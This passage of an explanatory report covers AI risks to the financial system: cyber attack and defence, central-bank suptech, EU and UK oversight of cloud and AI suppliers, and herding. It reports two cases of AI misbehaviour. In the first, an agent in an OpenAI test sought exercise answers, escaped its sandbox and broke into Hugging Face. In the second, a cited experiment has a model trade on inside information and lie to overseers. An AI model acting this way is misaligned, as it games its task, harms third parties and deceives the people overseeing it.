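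By September, supervisors had mostly decided against new AI-specific rules. Crisanto and colleagues found that supervisors were instead asking firms to follow existing rules faster. The European Central Bank wanted action plans from large banks by 31 October. Germany's supervisor, BaFin, set up a division for short IT inspections, and Hong Kong's monetary authority created a task force to share information about threats. In its guidance, a British group of authorities and firms expected the time for fixing flaws to shrink from weeks to days, and in some cases hours. This approach makes sense where the old precautions still work, as many would have in Mexico, but firms that were already slow have the most to do.

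### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Aldasoro and colleagues describe in their bulletin a basic advantage for attackers, who need only one way in, while defenders have to protect every system all the time. If AI makes it cheaper to search for flaws, attackers can therefore benefit more than defenders, even if both adopt it equally fast. Banks may also search too little, because a bank that finds a flaw in widely used software bears the cost of the search while most of the benefit goes to the software's other users.

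Defenders are also slow to fix known flaws. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of critical vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Verizon figures that Crisanto and colleagues cite. Restricting the best models to trusted users gives defenders a head start, but perhaps a short one. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills.

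Defenders can use that head start to search their own code before attackers get similar tools, and once everyone has installed a fix, that flaw is gone. Monthly security fixes to the Firefox web browser rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. The number of critical software flaws published worldwide also rose, from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 after 1 April 2026. This increase is harder to interpret, because publishing a flaw helps users fix it but also helps attackers find it. In early September, Martin reported that nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws.

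An accident in July 2026 offers evidence for both sides. During an internal OpenAI test, an AI agent that was meant to solve security exercises instead went looking for the answers. It escaped its restricted environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and supplied a lot of computing power, so an ordinary criminal could not easily have done the same. But the target was a real company's live system. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and to help analyse more than 17,000 events in hours rather than days.

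For now, attackers probably have the advantage against institutions that take weeks to install a patch, as many banks do for good reasons. Their advantage is less clear against a firm that uses the same models to check its software first and can recover quickly. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI could transform defence but won't do so automatically. If the number of fixes falls even as the models searching for flaws improve, defenders may be running out of old bugs to fix. If it stays high, banks will have to keep patching at a pace their testing wasn't designed for.

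## What she asked central banks and supervisors to do

Skingsley advised central banks and supervisors to learn about technology by building it, share what they learned, improve their supervisory tools, and keep people responsible for interest rates. She offered only the advice about sharing in response to the AI risks she listed in Mauritius. Her other advice was about technology in general or about AI's mistakes, so applying it to concentration, herding or cyber attacks takes some interpretation.

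### Learning by building

In Philadelphia, Skingsley gave three reasons for central banks to follow new technology. They have to understand the economy to set interest rates, they have to know how the banks they oversee use technology, and they run important systems themselves, including the ones that settle large payments every day. Running these systems gives them "skin in the technology game", she said, and sets them apart from regulators in other industries. An aviation regulator, for example, doesn't fly passengers, but a central bank that misjudges a technology may leave its own payment system outdated or open to attack.

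Skingsley concluded that central banks need to experiment to understand a technology well enough to make policy. Her main example was the railway. Adam Smith, writing about 250 years ago, didn't mention railways as a rival to roads and ships, yet a century later they had transformed British transport, after a financial bubble and some terrible accidents. In Mauritius, she told the central bank to expect some experiments to fail. She also recommended a separate computing environment where an innovation team can experiment without affecting the bank's core systems.

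This could help with AI risk, because a central bank that has tried to replace one language model with another knows how long the switch takes and can ask better questions about a commercial bank's backup plan. It can also give several models the same data and see how often they agree. Project Logos, the BIS's simulated market, uses this approach to study herding.

But a central bank that rents its AI from a large developer depends on that developer, just as the developer's other customers do. *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a BIS report to the G20 governments published four months after her departure, warned that outages at vendors could impair central banks' own work. Supervisors might then lose their tools at the same time as the banks they are trying to help.

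### A community of practice

In Mauritius, Skingsley proposed a "community of practice" in which central banks would pool their expertise, data and the AI tools they had built. She didn't say who would belong to it or what members would have to share. Hyun Song Shin, the BIS's head of research, had made the same call that June. In *Central banks must prepare for profound impact of AI, BIS says* (2024), Jones quotes him as wanting central banks to share "the models themselves" as well as data.

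Sharing makes economic sense because adapting a model costs much more than copying it. In one example from the BIS, researchers retrained open models on thousands of central bank speeches and papers, which raised the models' accuracy in interpreting the language of monetary policy from roughly 50–60% to about 90%. A small central bank that can't afford such work could still use the retrained models. Central banks could also buy commercial data together.

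Authorities that share information may also find dependencies that none of them can see alone. Suppose one AI supplier serves two of the 20 banks in each of ten countries. Each national supervisor may not worry about a supplier with a tenth of the market. Together, the supervisors would see that 20 banks across the ten countries could lose the same service at once. Pooling information also helps fight financial crime. The BIS reports that in Project Aurora's tests on artificial data, pooling helped find up to three times as many complex money laundering schemes as rule-based monitoring did.

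After the ten supervisors have shared information, though, the 20 banks still rent from the same supplier. Somebody has to pay for an alternative and check that the banks can switch to it. Cooperation among authorities also doesn't make the banks' models differ. It could even make the authorities more alike, since supervisors who all use the same model to look for trouble may all miss the same thing. They would be wise to share data and methods but keep more than one model in use.

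Skingsley came closest to giving advice on concentration at the end of the Mauritius speech, when she said AI should be "in the public square rather than in walled gardens". She had used the same image in *Walk the Talk* for large technology companies, which she said were good at stifling competition. Central banks can publish their own tools, but that won't give banks a substitute for a leading commercial model.

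### Better tools for supervisors

Skingsley devoted her London speech of April 2024 to suptech. She asked authorities to be honest about their progress and to work more openly with private firms. She cited the survey she would use again in Mauritius, which put suptech deployment at over 90%, and added that 80% of the institutions had their own staff or other resources for building such tools. However, she said there was "a lot of experimentation but little deployment". Most of the tools were at an early stage and mainly digitised or automated existing work, and many of those built in-house never got past the prototype.

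Both parts of that account can be true if the 90% includes every authority with at least one tool in use, even an authority with one working dashboard and nine abandoned prototypes.

The Hub's London Centre had also surveyed companies that sell suptech. Half said they couldn't see what authorities needed most, and over two thirds complained that procurement was too long or complex. Skingsley defended the purpose of procurement rules, since public bodies must spend money fairly and openly, but she worried that slow purchasing would leave only large, established sellers in the market. She wanted authorities to explain their needs, hold more events where vendors can show their products, and make it easier for small firms to bid. *Building a more diverse suptech ecosystem*, which presents the survey results, recommends much the same and also calls for better arrangements for secure collaboration.

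These figures are weak evidence of whether supervisors were ready for AI risk, because suptech includes dashboards and automated licensing, which may involve no AI. Even a supervisor that processes banks' reports very well may not know which banks rent the same model. Finding out takes hardly any suptech, since a supervisor can ask each bank for a list of its suppliers. It can also make each bank test its backup plan. The complaints about procurement may be right, but they come from companies that want to sell more.

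Other research supports Skingsley's doubts about deployment. Prenio, in *Peering through the hype* (2024), found that authorities with a suptech strategy were more likely to have tools that were critical to their supervision. *Making suptech work*, a study of 112 authorities, found that a dedicated suptech unit was the strongest driver of moving from experiments to deployment, while reliance on in-house development was associated with early-stage experiments. This qualifies her Philadelphia advice, because an authority can learn a lot from building prototypes without ever using one. Almost half of 43 authorities in a more recent survey still had fragmented systems, according to Starling Insights' *The Role of Governance and Culture in SupTech Integration* (2026).

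### How far authorities had come by late 2025

The BIS's October 2025 report describes AI tools that supervisors were already using. The US Federal Reserve has one that finds relevant passages among millions of files. Brazil's central bank has one that identifies borrowers whose lenders are understating the likely losses on their loans. In a survey from late 2024, only 5% of central banks said they were not discussing AI for their own use.

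The BIS counted nine Innovation Hub projects that used AI, one more than Jones had reported in June 2024. It listed only one as completed, Project Ellipse, which alerts supervisors to news about the firms they watch. The projects covered subjects such as bank inspections, money laundering, climate data and inflation. None mainly aimed to find out which AI models banks share or whether those models react alike. Project Insight probably comes closest in method, since it uses AI to extract supply-chain links between companies from documents. A similar tool might map banks' AI suppliers if the banks disclosed them.

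Nearly nine in ten central banks said recruitment had become harder, especially for cyber security, IT, fintech and AI jobs. The BIS thought cooperation would help them make better use of scarce staff, and proposed a "community of practice", as Shin had 16 months earlier. The report also repeated the BIS's earlier warning about herding, though sharing tools among central banks does little to prevent it.

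### People and interest rates

Skingsley told Reuters in June 2024 that AI should not set interest rates. "We like to hold humans accountable," she said. Jones gives two further reasons: the new models were untested, and they can "hallucinate", or present false information as fact. Interest rates affect people's mortgages and jobs, and a parliament can question a central bank governor about rate decisions. A governor who had simply followed a model might have no good answer, especially if nobody could explain how the model reached its result.

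Her remark was only about interest rates, which committees usually decide at scheduled meetings weeks apart, so there is time to check a model's work. She didn't say whether a person should also approve every trade, loan or emergency measure. Human approval may do little to stop herding. If 50 fund managers use similar models and each approves a sensible recommendation to sell, the funds still sell together.

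### Oversight of suppliers in the EU and UK

None of this advice would require banks to find a second supplier, or require suppliers to become more reliable. The Hub had no mandate to set rules, so Skingsley could not impose such measures, though she could have recommended them to the supervisors in her audience. In *Walk the Talk*, she called regulation and supervision "a necessity if innovations are to be used in real life", the step after research and experiment, but she didn't say what the rules for AI suppliers should be.

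The EU already had a law that could apply to them. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets EU financial authorities oversee technology companies that the financial system depends on. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how they chose the first group. They collected the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, then assessed each provider's importance to the system, its role in critical functions and how easily customers could replace it. Companies could object before the final decision.

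The authorities named 19 providers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A lead overseer can demand information from them, carry out inspections, issue recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose financial penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who helps direct the oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining.

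Many of the largest suppliers are American, which may limit what the EU can make them do. Clancy and Pielichata reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (2026) that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list included some EU subsidiaries. In January 2026 the EU authorities agreed to cooperate on oversight with their British counterparts (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, 2026).

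In July 2026, Britain named Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as its first four "critical third parties". The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says regulators can gather information from them, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. These powers cover only the systemic services the companies provide to the financial sector. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee had called on the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The July list included no specialist AI developer.

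Both regimes therefore apply to cloud companies before specialist model developers. An overseer can check whether Microsoft's data centres would survive a power cut, but this check gives it no direct authority over a separate company that decides when to change or withdraw a model.

Better oversight of a supplier also doesn't give firms a backup. In the earlier example of ten banks that share a provider, oversight might cut the provider's downtime from 0.2% to 0.1%, but all ten banks would still lose service at the same time. Both regimes leave financial firms responsible for managing their own suppliers, so the firms have to arrange any alternative. The European Central Bank gave more specific advice in November 2026, recommending that firms map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and prepare fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur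 la dépendance aux géants de l'IA*.

### Authorities' own AI and automatic lending

Overseeing suppliers doesn't solve herding. In May 2025, while Skingsley still headed the Hub, the economists Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) proposed measures to address it in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*.

They start from the choice each bank faces after a shock. It can help calm the market by holding its assets or even buying more, or it can sell before everyone else does. AI makes both reactions faster, so small shocks may fade sooner, but a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. Banks' AI systems will also factor in how the central bank is likely to respond. If the central bank looks unprepared, selling early becomes more attractive, so the expectation of a slow response could make a crisis more likely.

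Danielsson and Uthemann note that central banks often left AI to their data, IT or innovation divisions at first. They want financial stability staff to take a central role, working alongside AI specialists. Supervisors would track which AI systems each part of a bank uses and how the bank trained them, especially in the treasury, which manages the bank's cash. This goes further than collecting data on suppliers, which the FSB found authorities doing.

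They also want authorities to have their own AI systems, linked directly to those of banks. An authority could describe a fall in bond prices, query each bank's system on how it would react and add up the answers. If most would sell, the authority would have found a danger before it appeared in the market. The banks would not have to share their underlying data. The authorities could train a common model through federated learning, which Aurora also tested.

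This depends on the answers being reliable. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment in which a language model, told to make profits and obey securities law, traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers. A bank's system might give a supervisor a reassuring answer and then act differently in a crisis. The authority's own system could also miss the same risks as the banks' systems, since Danielsson and Uthemann expect that central banks will have to rely on outside vendors.

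Their most radical proposal is for central banks to lend automatically when market indicators cross a set level. Suppose a bank holds bonds that are normally worth 100, but panicking buyers offer only 80. If the central bank lends 90 against them, the bank can raise cash without selling. If all banks know in advance that the loan will be available, they have less reason to rush to sell.

A badly chosen trigger could release money when nothing is wrong or withhold it in a real crisis. Banks might also keep less cash because they count on the loan, a form of moral hazard. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest setting collateral requirements in advance and lending less than the collateral is worth. These measures would protect the central bank against some losses but wouldn't help it decide where to set the trigger.

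Danielsson and Uthemann also consider letting the central bank's AI test possible responses during a crisis and carry out the best one, with or without human supervision. But they also argue that AI is least reliable in a crisis, because each crisis differs from those in its training data. A fixed trigger avoids some of this problem because people can examine the rule beforehand.

A fixed trigger also fits Skingsley's view of accountability better, because named officials would choose the level and could answer for it later. If an AI chose the response within minutes, officials could still take responsibility for switching it on, but they might not be able to explain why it lent to one bank and not another.
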